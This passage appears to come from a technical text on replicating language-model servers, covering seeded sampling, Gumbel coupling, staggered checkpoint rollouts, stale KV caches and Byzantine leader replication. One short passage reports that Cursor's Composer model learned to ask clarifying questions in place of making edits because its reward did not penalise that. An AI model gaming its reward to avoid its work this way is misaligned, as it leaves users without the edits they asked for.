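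These were all faults, unlike ordinary rounding differences, which can occur without either machine being at fault. A sampler that drops the most probable token is broken. The December problem shows how a rounding difference can become a fault when one part of a program relies on another part having rounded the same way.

Faults and normal hardware differences can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A single differing byte on EigenAI's matched H100s is a sign that something is wrong. But long answers from a TPU and a GPU would often differ even if both worked perfectly, so a mismatch between them is weak evidence of a fault. Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, which missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic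 has since promised evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and continuous quality evaluations on the systems that serve customers.

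## Random sampling and how small differences grow

Most of the tests on rounding and hardware used greedy decoding. When a model samples instead, two copies can disagree even if their logits match bit for bit, because each may draw a different token. Copies that sample can still be replicas, because a second copy with the same sampler state can repeat a draw even though the shop can't predict it.

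Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with a program that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor. Each copy samples 40 tokens using its own random number generator, and both generators start from the same seed. The program then checks that the two sequences match.

### A seed for each request

The log should record the seed as part of the command, next to the customer's message. The random number for a token should then depend only on the request's seed s and the token's position t. *CoRun* writes this number as R(s, t).

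Copies that start from the same seed can still choose different actions if each copy uses one random number generator for all its requests. Suppose the generator's next two numbers are 0.31 and 0.72. In the toy refund agent, a number below 0.637 selects an order lookup and one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects an escalation. On copy A the refund request is alone, so it gets 0.31 and the agent looks up the order. On copy B another customer's request takes 0.31 first, so the refund request gets 0.72 and the agent escalates the case. Servers switch between requests after every token, so another request can take a number at any point in an answer.

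*CoRun* attaches the sampler state to the request instead of to its place in the batch. The dummy tokens that fill empty places never use up a real request's random numbers, and a request keeps its own sequence if it moves to another place. In a test on three large models, *CoRun* ran 32 prompts at temperature 0.6, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32. All the tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly, although each answer was at most eight tokens long.

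Counting by position also helps with recovery. A replica that takes over an answer at token 301 needs only the seed and the number 301, not the state of the crashed machine's random number generator.

### The same random number with different probabilities

Matching seeds guarantee matching tokens only if the probabilities match too, and differences in batching or hardware can change those slightly. Suppose one copy computes probabilities P = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) for approving a refund, asking for a photo and refusing, while another computes Q = (0.49, 0.30, 0.21). Under the cumulative method, which lays the probabilities end to end, the copies have these segments:

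| Copy | Approve | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 |
| Q | 0 to 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 1 |

If the number falls between 0.49 and 0.50, the first copy approves and the second asks. If it falls between 0.79 and 0.80, the first asks and the second refuses. The copies therefore disagree with probability 0.02.

The standard measure of how far apart two distributions are is the total variation distance:

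d = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) = 0.01

The disagreement is twice this distance because the segment for "ask" has moved, although its probability is the same on both copies. It can be much larger when there are more segments. If ten differently worded questions, each with probability 0.03, replace "ask", the distance is still 0.01, but there are now eleven boundaries between segments. Each has moved by 0.01, so the copies disagree with probability 0.11. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and so has many more boundaries.

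No method can get the disagreement below d. The probability that both copies choose a given token is at most the lower of the two probabilities they give it. These lower probabilities add up to 0.49 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.99, so the copies must disagree at least 1% of the time.

*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) describes a standard way to reach this minimum. The first copy sends its token and its probabilities to the second. If the first copy gave the token probability p and the second gives it q, the second keeps the token whenever q is at least p, and with probability q/p when q is smaller. If it doesn't keep the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which it gives more probability than the first copy did. In the example, the second copy keeps 98% of approvals and changes the rest to refusals. But the copies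 would have to exchange messages at every token.

### The Gumbel method

Daliri and colleagues show that copies can come close to the minimum without exchanging any messages. For each token i in the vocabulary, both copies generate the same random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 from the shared seed. Each copy then chooses the token with the smallest value of

−ln(uᵢ) / pᵢ

This works like a race in which each token's value is its finishing time. A token with a higher probability tends to finish sooner, and token i wins with probability exactly pᵢ. A slight change in pᵢ changes the finishing time only slightly, so the winner changes only if the race was close.

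Token j wins both copies' races with probability

1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ) ≥ min(pⱼ, qⱼ) / Σᵢ max(pᵢ, qᵢ)

The inequality follows from multiplying the top and bottom of the left side by the smaller of pⱼ and qⱼ. Summed over all tokens, the smaller probabilities come to 1 − d and the larger ones to 1 + d. The copies therefore match with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d) and disagree with probability at most

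2d/(1 + d)

For d = 0.01 this bound is 0.0198, and the exact formula gives about 0.013 for P and Q. The formula still gives 0.013 when ten questions replace one, whereas the cumulative method gave 0.11 in that case.

If the copies exchange no messages, no method can beat the bound for every pair of distributions. Suppose there are three copies and three tokens, and each copy splits its probability equally between two tokens, leaving out a different one. The distance between any two copies is ½. The three copies can never all choose the same token, so at most one of the three pairs matches on any draw. At least one pair therefore matches no more than a third of the time, which equals the bound, (1 − ½)/(1 + ½).

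According to *DiFR*, most modern inference engines, including vLLM, use the Gumbel method because it is efficient on GPUs, while Hugging Face's software uses the cumulative method. Two copies with the same seed and probabilities can therefore draw different tokens if they run on different engines.

### From one token to a whole answer

Let e be the probability that two copies choose different next tokens when their texts have matched so far. They match on the first token with probability 1 − e, on the first two with probability (1 − e)², and on the first T with probability

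(1 − e)^T

This assumes that e is the same at every position.

| e | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

In practice, e is often nearer the bottom of this table. In *DiFR*, a reference copy read text from other copies and computed which token it would have drawn at each position with the same seed. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, about 99% of tokens matched across two types of GPU, different numbers of GPUs and two engines. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, almost all tokens matched when the set-up was the same, and 95–98% matched when it differed. With the wrong seed, 76–85% still matched, because a model often gives one token nearly all the probability.

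The constant rate e is a simplification. In Thinking Machines' Feynman test, at most 8% of pairs of answers matched over all 1,000 tokens. A constant e would have to be at least 0.0026 to produce so few matches, and about 23% of pairs would then have split within the first 102 tokens. None did, because the risk of splitting is concentrated at points where the model could plausibly continue in more than one way.

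Averaging the divergence rate over different requests can also mislead. Suppose half of a shop's requests never diverge and the other half diverge at a rate of 0.0002 per token. With the average rate of 0.0001, the formula gives 37% matching answers after 10,000 tokens, but 57% would match.

### Greedy decoding and near ties

With greedy decoding, both copies in the example approve the refund, because approval ranks first under both P and Q. If no logit differs between the copies by more than ε, their top choices can differ only when the top two logits are within 2ε of each other.

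In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a small Qwen model both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of positions overall. In a comparison of number formats on one type of GPU, the top token changed at 320 positions in bfloat16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

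A flip rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others. In bfloat16, batching changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions in 256-token texts but at none in 512-token texts. A developer who tested only the longer texts would have concluded that batching had no effect.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared greedy decoding in ordinary batches with a deterministic reference. Across five models, between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens differed where the preceding text still matched. These rates are similar to those *DiFR* found with sampling and shared seeds, so switching off sampling may do little to make copies agree. When tokens differed on the Llama and Qwen models, the other run's token was always among the top three candidates. But in about 10% of the differences on a DeepSeek reasoning model, the other run's token ranked below the top 50,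 which is hard to explain by a near tie.

A server can detect a near tie from its own logits, without comparing them with another copy's. Chu and colleagues' system recomputes a token with deterministic kernels only when the top two logits are close. This made all the test outputs match. The system recomputed 18.56% of tokens on Llama 3.1 8B and 49.5% on the reasoning model.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned small models to widen the gap between their two highest logits. The share of answers to school mathematics problems that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining changes occurred at gaps as large as before, so fine-tuning made changes rarer but did not establish a gap size that guarantees agreement.

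### After the first different token

Chu and colleagues also tracked how far the KV cache was from the reference. Before the first different token, the difference stayed small and didn't grow measurably. At that token, in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it jumped by a factor of 41 for one half of the cache and 44 for the other. In these tests, the text changed because a small rounding difference happened to fall on a near tie, not because rounding differences had slowly built up.

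From then on, the copies continue different texts, so later probabilities can differ. A shared seed no longer helps much, because the same random numbers now select from different distributions. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent whose database query filters for "active" records in one run and for "active" and "pending" records in another. The queries differ by a few tokens but return different data, and the agent bases its next step on the result.

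Whether the final decision changes depends partly on where the texts first differ. If the refund agent states its decision within the first 20 tokens, two copies with e = 0.01 will match through those tokens about 82% of the time, and later differences affect only the explanation. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it decides, and with the same e, the texts will almost certainly differ by then.

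The copies can still reach the same decision if the facts clearly favor it. Two copies may word the same step differently, or do a calculation in a different order, and still get the same result. In Verma's tests, prefix caching changed the text on far more mathematics problems than it changed whether the answer was correct. A refund case that the shop's policy leaves open has no fixed answer for the copies to converge on.

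### What providers promise about seeds

A shop that uses a hosted model can log a seed with each request, but it can't choose the batch or the hardware. Google Cloud accordingly promises only a "best effort" to return the same response to repeated requests with a fixed seed, without guaranteeing deterministic output, in *Content generation parameters*. The seed is random unless the caller sets one. Sample code in the Japanese edition, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, still sets a seed for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

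OpenAI introduced seeds in 2023 together with a "system fingerprint", which identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings behind an answer. Customers could log the fingerprint to see when the service had changed, which OpenAI said might happen a few times a year. Even when the seed, settings and fingerprint matched, OpenAI promised only that outputs would "mostly be identical".

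OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the interface that offered seeds, now recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that Responses has no seed setting and that the older interface lists its seed setting as deprecated.

Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, describes the seed as a preview feature and doesn't guarantee determinism either. It warns that even with a seed, calls with a higher limit on output length are generally less deterministic. This is consistent with the growth formula if the higher limit leads to longer answers.

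## Weight updates that reach copies at different times

OpenAI expected its system fingerprints to change a few times a year, but some companies now replace a model's weights several times a day. The new weights may not reach every copy at once.

Suppose the shop's two copies share a log, use the same seeds and compute identical bits. At noon, the company that runs them loads a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, onto copy A. Copy B gets it at 12:20. The weights are part of a model server's state, so premise 1, which requires equal starting states, fails for those twenty minutes. If A approves a refund and B refuses it during that time, neither has made a computing error, and rerunning the request on the same two checkpoints will reproduce the disagreement.

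### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own programming model, Composer. In March 2026, it could release an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle is short because training works better on data from the same version that the company is training.

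Cursor also runs A/B tests, in which it deliberately gives users different versions and compares the results. In tests of an improved Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often.

Checkpoints can differ by far more than rounding error. Cursor's Composer model once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward. If one copy had received such an update and another hadn't, they could disagree about whether to edit a file.

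Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now lists Grok under its models, so the company's practice may have changed since March. Other update cycles are even shorter. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint of Tab, its model for predicting a programmer's next edit, and collect data for the next one. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose servers fetch new weights every ten minutes.

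### How often two copies have different weights

In an invented example, a company releases a checkpoint every five hours and installs it across its copies at a steady rate over 30 minutes. Versions are then mixed for 30 of every 300 minutes, or 10% of the time. When a share x of the copies has the new checkpoint, two copies picked at random have different versions with probability 2x(1 − x). This rises from 0 at the start of the rollout to ½ in the middle, then falls back to 0. Its average is

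∫₀¹ 2x(1 − x) dx = 1/3

Two randomly chosen copies that receive the same request at the same moment have different versions in about 3.3% of cases (10% × 1/3). The same calculation works for other schedules.

| Schedule | Time with mixed versions | Paired requests that reach different versions |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute rollout every 5 hours | 10% | 3.3% |
| 30-minute rollout every 2 hours | 25% | 8.3% |
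| Each rollout lasts until the next begins | 100% | 33.3% |
| Permanent A/B test, half the copies each | 100% | 50% |

The third row applies if a new version appears every ten minutes and each server fetches weights every ten minutes, with fetch times spread evenly across the fleet.

These figures count differences in version, and two checkpoints may well give the same answer on an easy refund. Longer tasks are more likely to overlap with a rollout. In the five-hour example, an agent that works for two hours has a 50% chance of overlap, because it overlaps if it starts during the rollout or in the two hours before it.

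### Activating a checkpoint through the log

The copies can avoid mixed versions by treating the update as a command:

1. **Preload.** Each copy downloads the new checkpoint while it continues to answer with the old one.
2. **Verify.** The copy computes a hash of the new weights, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any bit changes. It compares the hash with the one the trainer published.
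3. **Commit.** Once enough copies report that they are ready, the leader proposes a log entry that activates the checkpoint with that hash at slot k.
4. **Switch.** Every copy uses the old weights for slots before k and the new weights from slot k on.

Copies may reach slot k at different times, but they all process each slot with the same weights. Activating the new weights is a command that changes the state, so the inductive proof of the replication theorem covers it.

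The hash matters because companies often keep a model's name when they replace its weights. It should cover the weights as the copy uses them, since many engines convert weights to a format with fewer bits per number. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that checks this conversion at four stages, including the export of new weights to the inference engines.

Copies of a large model may download only the changes to its weights. While training Composer 2, Cursor uploaded the differences between successive checkpoints, and clusters in the US and Europe each rebuilt the weights from those differences, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Each set was a few gigabytes, though the model has about a trillion weights. If a cluster skipped a set, its weights would be wrong from then on, and a hash check would reveal the error.

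*RecoGEM* (2026), a serving system for recommendation models, prepares and validates a new model version in the background. It then briefly holds new requests, lets those already running finish on the old version, and switches. Each request therefore runs on a single version, but two servers can still switch at different points in the log unless a log entry specifies the slot where they switch.

Paxos changes its list of replicas in a similar way, but the change has to wait a few slots. New weights don't affect who may vote, so they can take effect in the next slot if the copies have loaded them. A mistaken update is also easier to correct than the faulty decree on Lamport's island, because the servers that keep the log can still vote to restore the old weights.

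If copies activate a weight update through the log, the update must be ordered relative to nearly every request, which burdens services whose requests otherwise need no order. A gateway can instead attach the checkpoint's hash to each request, so that any copy with that checkpoint gives the same answer. If a customer presses "send" twice, the gateway might still attach the old hash to one message and the new hash to the other, unless it detects the repeat.

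### Requests in progress

When a copy reaches slot k, it may still be writing an answer to a request from an earlier slot. The simplest rule is that every request keeps the checkpoint that was active in its slot. A copy must then either finish its old requests before switching or hold both checkpoints in memory. At one byte per weight, an extra checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes about a terabyte. *Mutable Inference* (2026) proposes a chip that updates weights while it answers. The chip records which computations are using each version of the weights and keeps that version until they finish.

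Developers who train models by reinforcement learning often change the weights in the middle of an answer, since waiting for the longest answer leaves GPUs idle. In *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025), each engine pauses briefly to receive new weights and then continues its unfinished texts. On 128 GPUs, this method reached the same rewards about twice as fast as a conventional one. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to four times the throughput from changing weights this way, with no loss of accuracy.

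A text generated this way comes from several checkpoints, the oldest of which generated its beginning. Piché and colleagues tested the effect on a seven-billion-weight model by switching to the next checkpoint about every 64 tokens, in texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The distribution of the mixed texts stayed close to the newest checkpoint's, and closer than the distribution of texts generated entirely by an old checkpoint.

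This is distributional agreement, which is enough for training because the training program can correct for small differences in probability. *Li²SAO* (2026), for example, stores the probability of each token under the version that chose it. Replicas, however, must choose the same tokens. If one copy switches after token 500 and another after token 510, they may choose different tokens in between. Replicas could switch in the middle of an answer only if the log also specified the token at which to switch.

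### KV caches built with old weights

After a copy switches to new weights, it may still hold a KV cache built with the old ones. The new model can usually read this cache without an error because the stored numbers have the same layout. But *KVShareArena* (2026) points out that caches with the same layout can still hold different values.

Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, gave an updated DeepSeek model its predecessor's KV cache. On three sets of questions about longer texts, the first token typically arrived 2.1 to 5.1 times as fast. But across five tasks under greedy decoding, only 41% to 85% of the updated model's answers were identical to those it gave with its own cache.

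Task scores don't always reflect these differences. The score changed by only 0.3 points on the task with the fewest matching answers, but fell by 7 points on another. When asked where Thomas E. Noell's father died, the model answered "Washington, D.C." with its own cache and "St. Louis, Missouri" with the old cache. The text it had read linked St. Louis with the son.

Training systems differ on whether to keep old caches after a weight update. *Motif 3* (2026) keeps them, and Piché and colleagues found that keeping them increased divergence only slightly. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that clears them so that versions never mix. Clearing the caches also makes it easier for a replica to recover from the log. If the other replicas have kept their old caches, the recovering replica must process each conversation's early text with the old weights and the rest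 with the new ones. If every replica clears its caches at slot k, the recovering replica needs only the full text and the new weights.

During a gradual update, copies with old weights may share a store of KV caches with copies that have new weights. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, examined three programs that connect vLLM to such stores. None included the weight version in the key that identifies a cache entry, so a copy could load an entry computed with different weights.

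They tested the harm from using the wrong cache with pairs of checkpoints trained to give opposite labels to reviews, a much larger change than most updates make. When one checkpoint used the other's cache, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 75.0% on a model with half a billion weights. On a model with 32 billion weights, it fell from 95.7% to 94.3%, which could be chance. In a test with two publicly released checkpoints, 18 of 20 prompts used the wrong cache, but accuracy stayed at 94%.

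Copies routinely restart during an update, and a copy that has just started is the most likely to reuse cache entries computed with different weights, because its own cache is empty and it looks up every request in the shared store. Including a fingerprint of the weights in the cache key fixes this, and doing so caused no measurable delay in Song and colleagues' tests.

### Late copies and rollback

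If the switch has to wait for every copy, the slowest one determines the delay. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where all engines stop generating until each has installed the complete new version. A public service could instead commit the activation when, for example, 95 of 100 copies are ready. The other five may finish the slots before k but must then stop until they have loaded the checkpoint, because they would diverge if they continued with the old weights. Like other lagging replicas, they give late but consistent answers.

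A rollback is another log entry, which reactivates the old checkpoint at a later slot. It is quick if the copies have kept the old weights, but it restores only the weights. The bad version's answers remain in the conversations, and the refunds it issued remain paid. The copies still agree, because they all ran the bad version over the same slots.

Replaying a log also requires every checkpoint that it activates, which is about 1,750 a year if there is a new one every five hours. Cursor sent its clusters only the differences between checkpoints, and storing those differences would take far less space than storing each checkpoint whole.

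### Who does the training

Copies can get new weights in three ways.

| Arrangement | Can premise 1 hold? |
|---|---|
| One trainer distributes checkpoints | Yes, if all copies activate the same checkpoint at the same slot |
| Every copy repeats the same training | Yes, if training is deterministic and all copies use the same starting state and examples, in the same order |
| Each copy learns from its own users | Only among copies that receive the same updates |

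With one trainer, the training itself need not be repeatable. It happens once, and the copies only have to receive identical results.

*Online Learning for LLMs* (Derehag, 2026) shows on a small scale that a second machine can also reproduce the training. A server answered questions and, after each answer, updated an adapter, a set of about 1.1 million extra weights attached to a small fixed model. A second machine with the same type of GPU read the text of each exchange from a log and repeated the computation. The adapter and the optimizer state (the running values that training carries from one update to the next) matched bit for bit in all twelve updates checked.

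Six of these exchanges filled 22 kilobytes of log, while the six updated adapters came to 26 megabytes. Replay therefore transfers less data, but a hundred copies would each have to repeat the same training. The test involved one user, one small model and one type of GPU. Larger training runs would also need kernels that add numbers in a fixed order, like those DeepSeek built.

Copies that learn separately have different weights after their first update, and a shared activation entry can't restore agreement if each copy keeps learning from different examples. *LOCAL* (2026) describes models that learn this way on users' own devices. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Copies serving one organization could still be replicas, with that organization's weights as part of their shared state, but they would not need to agree with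 another organization's copies.

### Changes outside the weights

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to remove Claude's old reasoning once but removed it on every later turn. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
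- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. It removed the instruction on April 20.

None of these changes altered the weights, and Anthropic's API was unaffected. Because each change reached different users at different times, the result looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that Anthropic's early statements had implied that nothing was wrong.

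A log entry should identify the whole configuration, including the system prompt, the default settings and the software that manages the conversation, because an entry that identified only the weights would not have recorded any of the three changes. Part of Claude Code runs on customers' computers, which Anthropic can't switch at a chosen slot, so each request has to include those settings. Claude Code already does this for reasoning effort. When Cursor tested Composer 2 during training, it kept the whole configuration constant by running one unchanging version of its server software and editor for each test.

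### Gradual rollout as a safety measure

Switching every copy at slot k exposes every customer to a bad checkpoint at once, so starting the rollout with a few customers can limit the damage. Tests before release can miss a problem. Anthropic tested a new system prompt for several weeks without finding a decline, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop. It has since promised trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its models less capable.

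How much a small trial protects customers depends on how the company discovers a fault. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and a new checkpoint mishandles one in a thousand. If complaints take a day to reveal the problem, a full switch causes 1,000 mistakes and a trial on 5% of customers causes 50. But if the company recognizes the fault only after 200 mistakes, either approach causes 200 mistakes, and the trial takes four days to reach that number.

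A gradual rollout is compatible with premise 1 if the log assigns versions to customers instead of copies. An entry could activate the new checkpoint at slot k for customers whose identifiers fall in a chosen 5%. Later entries could raise the share or return it to zero. Each copy can work out from the log which version should handle a request, and pass the request on if it doesn't hold that version. A customer who presses "send" twice then gets the same weights both times. Two customers with identical complaints may still get different decisions, as can happen in any trial on real customers.

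Recording the assignment also makes faults easier to find, because the company can compare customers who had the new version with those who didn't. Cursor's A/B tests rely on this comparison. In the Claude Code case, overlapping changes to different groups made the cause harder to identify.

Trials are hard to fit into a five-hour cycle. A one-day trial of each checkpoint would still be running when the next four were ready. If Cursor waited for the trial to finish, its training data would come from an older version, which the short cycle is meant to avoid. A company that updates this often must accept shorter trials or slower learning.

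## Recording what the model did instead of rerunning it

Fixed kernels, shared seeds and matching hardware all help a second copy of a model reproduce what the first one computed. Database engineers have an older solution, in which one replica makes every choice and records it in a log. The other replicas copy the recorded result instead of repeating the computation, so the computation doesn't have to be repeatable.

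*Vive la Différence* (2013), a comparison of three replication protocols, distinguishes active from passive replication. In active replication, every replica runs every command. In passive replication, one replica, the primary or leader, runs the commands, and the backups only store the resulting states.

For a model server, each log entry then holds a message o together with the reply r that the leader's model gave. A backup adds both to its conversation history H:

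apply(H, (o, r)) = H + o + r

This step is deterministic because it doesn't run a model. Premise 3 therefore holds, and the replication theorem applies to the recorded conversations. The backups don't need the leader's type of GPU or even the model's weights. An auditor can replay a year of conversations without keeping the 1,750 checkpoints that may have produced them. Inference runs only once, on the leader, instead of once on each of five replicas.

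### Results depend on earlier results

Logging results requires more care than logging commands. In an example from *Vive la Différence*, a shared number starts at 3, and one client wants to add 1 while another wants to double it. A leader that adds first logs 4 and 8. A rival leader that doubles first logs 6 and 7. If the protocol fills each slot independently, it may choose 4 for the first slot and 7 for the second, a sequence that neither order of operations produces. If the slots held commands instead, each replica would compute the second number from the first.

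A half-written answer has the same problem. Suppose the leader logs its answer in pieces of 20 tokens, proposes two pieces at once, and crashes after only the second has reached another replica. Under the usual Paxos rule, the new leader commits the second piece and fills the gap before it with a no-op. The customer then gets an answer with 20 tokens missing from the middle.

*Rex* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that lets replicated servers use many processor cores at once. When several threads handle requests in parallel, the outcome can depend on which thread gets a lock first. A lock lets only one thread at a time change some shared data. In Rex, the leader runs the requests and records the order in which threads take and release locks. The replicas agree on this record through Paxos, and the backups rerun the requests in the recorded lock order. Threads that share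 no locks can still run in parallel. On 12-core machines, Rex achieved up to 16 times the throughput of standard state machine replication.

*Paxos Made Parallel*, a technical report on the same design, gives the rules that make this safe. The leader replies to a client only after the replicas have agreed on a record that includes the client's request. It leaves at most one slot undecided at a time, or resends the undecided entries with the next entry, so each agreed record extends the one before. A new leader replays the last agreed record to the end before it handles new requests, and a replaced leader rolls back to that point.

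Rex's backups also have to carry out operations such as opening a file during replay, whereas an ordinary debugging tool can return the recorded result without opening the file. A backup needs the file open because it may have to take over and read from it. A standby copy of a language model likewise has to rebuild the KV cache before it can continue an answer.

### When the leader may be faulty

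Rex tolerates only crashes, because its backups rely on the leader's record being correct. For systems with Byzantine faults, Cachin and colleagues distinguish three ways to replicate a program that may give different results on different machines.

| Approach | What happens |
|---|---|
| Order, then execute | The replicas agree on a command, each runs it, and all broadcast their outputs. A fixed rule picks one output. |
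| Execute, then order | Each replica runs the command provisionally. The leader looks for matching outputs and proposes one for the log. |
| Leader decides | The leader runs the command and broadcasts the output with evidence. The others check the evidence. |

Their protocol Sieve takes the second approach. With four replicas, which can tolerate one Byzantine fault (f = 1), it works as follows:

1. The leader sends a command to all four replicas.
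2. Each replica runs it provisionally and sends the leader a signed hash of its new state and reply.
3. The leader waits for 2f + 1 hashes, here three. If at least f + 1 of them match, here two, it proposes that output. Otherwise it proposes to skip the command.
4. The replicas check the signed hashes behind the proposal and use a Byzantine agreement protocol to enter it in the log.
5. Every replica adopts the agreed output. A replica that computed something else rolls back and gets the agreed state from one that signed for it.

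At most f replicas are faulty, so at least one of the f + 1 matching hashes comes from a correct replica. The protocol requires no information about the program it replicates. Cachin and colleagues designed it for smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that are nearly always deterministic but may contain occasional, hidden nondeterminism. They say it would not work for probabilistic functions.

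Sieve would also fail on most long answers from a language model, even with greedy decoding. In the Feynman test by Thinking Machines, two answers matched at most 7.7% of the time. With f = 1, two of three hashes would have to match. Three hashes form three pairs, so the chance of a match is at most 3 × 7.7%, or about 23%, and Sieve would skip at least 77% of these requests. With f = 2, three of five hashes would have to match, and Sieve would skip at least 94%.

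Short outputs suit Sieve much better. In *BlockLock*'s test, changing the batch altered only about 1% of tool calls, so a version of Sieve that hashed only the call to the refund tool would rarely skip a call. Comparing the meaning of answers instead of their bytes could also allow Sieve to accept more of them.

The third approach avoids the search for matching outputs. The leader's function also returns evidence ρ, which the others use to check the result:

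nondet-execute(s, o) → (s′, r, ρ)

verify-execution(s, o, s′, r, ρ) → true or false

For a language model, the evidence could be the seed. A second copy could read the leader's whole answer in one pass and check that the seed selects each token. If the two copies round differently, an honest leader may fail this check when two tokens are nearly tied. The check must therefore tolerate some mismatches, which also gives a dishonest leader some freedom. Correct replicas may also disagree about whether an answer passes. Cachin and colleagues allow for this by requiring only that each output that enters the log has been accepted by at least one correct replica.

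### Checking the leader's random numbers

Zhao's *Byzantine Fault Tolerance for Nondeterministic Applications* separates values that a leader can fix before it runs a command from those that emerge only during the run, such as the order of threads. A seed is the first kind, so the leader can put it in the log in advance, but the other replicas can't check whether the leader picked it fairly.

A dishonest leader could try seeds until one produces a particular answer. In the toy refund agent, a denial has probability 0.019, so the leader would need about 53 attempts on average to find a seed that produces one. To prevent this in card games and similar programs, Zhao proposes collecting random values from 2f + 1 replicas and giving the program all of them.

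Cachin and colleagues use a verifiable random function instead. The leader has a secret key and publishes a matching verification key. For each input, called a tag, the secret key determines exactly one output and lets the leader prove that the output is correct. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody without the secret key can predict the output. If the tag is the slot number, the leader gets only one seed for each slot and can't try another.

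The leader can still compute the seeds for future slots. Since it also assigns requests to slots, it could hold a request back until a convenient seed comes up. To prevent this, Cachin and colleagues suggest that the tag could instead be a hash of the request, provided that no two requests are identical. They also describe threshold coin tossing, in which the replicas generate the number jointly and no single replica can predict it until at least one correct replica has agreed to start.

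These methods control only the random draw. A faulty leader could still compute the wrong logits, so the replicas also need to check the answer itself.

### A leader that crashes after 600 tokens

Suppose the shop only needs to survive crashes. Copy A, the leader, is writing a long answer to a customer. It logs the tokens in pieces of 20, and the customer sees each piece only after a majority of the log servers has accepted it. A loses power after generating 612 tokens, 600 of which are in the log. The last 12 tokens are lost, but nobody has seen them.

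1. Copy B notices that A has gone silent and becomes leader with a higher ballot number. From the log it gets the prompt, the seed s and the 600 tokens.
2. B reads the prompt and the 600 tokens, which builds its own KV cache.
3. B chooses token 601 with the random number R(s, 601) and continues from there.
4. If A had only lost its network connection and now returns, the log servers reject its old ballot number. A discards tokens 601 to 612 and copies B's.

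The finished text is a normal answer from the model. Let x be the first 600 tokens and y the rest. If both copies assign the same probabilities, the chance of getting x from A and then y from B is

P(x) × P(y | x) = P(x, y)

When one copy of a model continues a text that another began, the probability of the whole text is exactly what it would be if a single copy had written it without interruption, or approximately that if the copies round differently. In either case, each token is one that the copy writing it could have chosen given the preceding text, so the log records a single valid history.

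B would probably have written something else if it had started from the customer's message alone. It might have asked for a photo of the parcel, but if A has already written that the shop will refund $40, B continues from that promise. B could still go back on the promise, because a model can reverse itself in the middle of an answer, and the log would record the reversal too. A shop can make a reversal less likely by logging the decision as a separate entry before the model writes its explanation.

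According to NVIDIA's *Request Migration Architecture*, the company's model-serving software, Dynamo, adds each new token to a stored copy of the request and keeps track of the remaining token budget, the stop conditions and the sampling settings. If a server fails, Dynamo sends the extended request to another one, and the customer sees one continuous answer. NVIDIA's user guide, *Request Migration*, lists the feature as off by default. Dynamo keeps the stored request in the component that receives customers' requests, whereas a Paxos system would keep it on several log servers.

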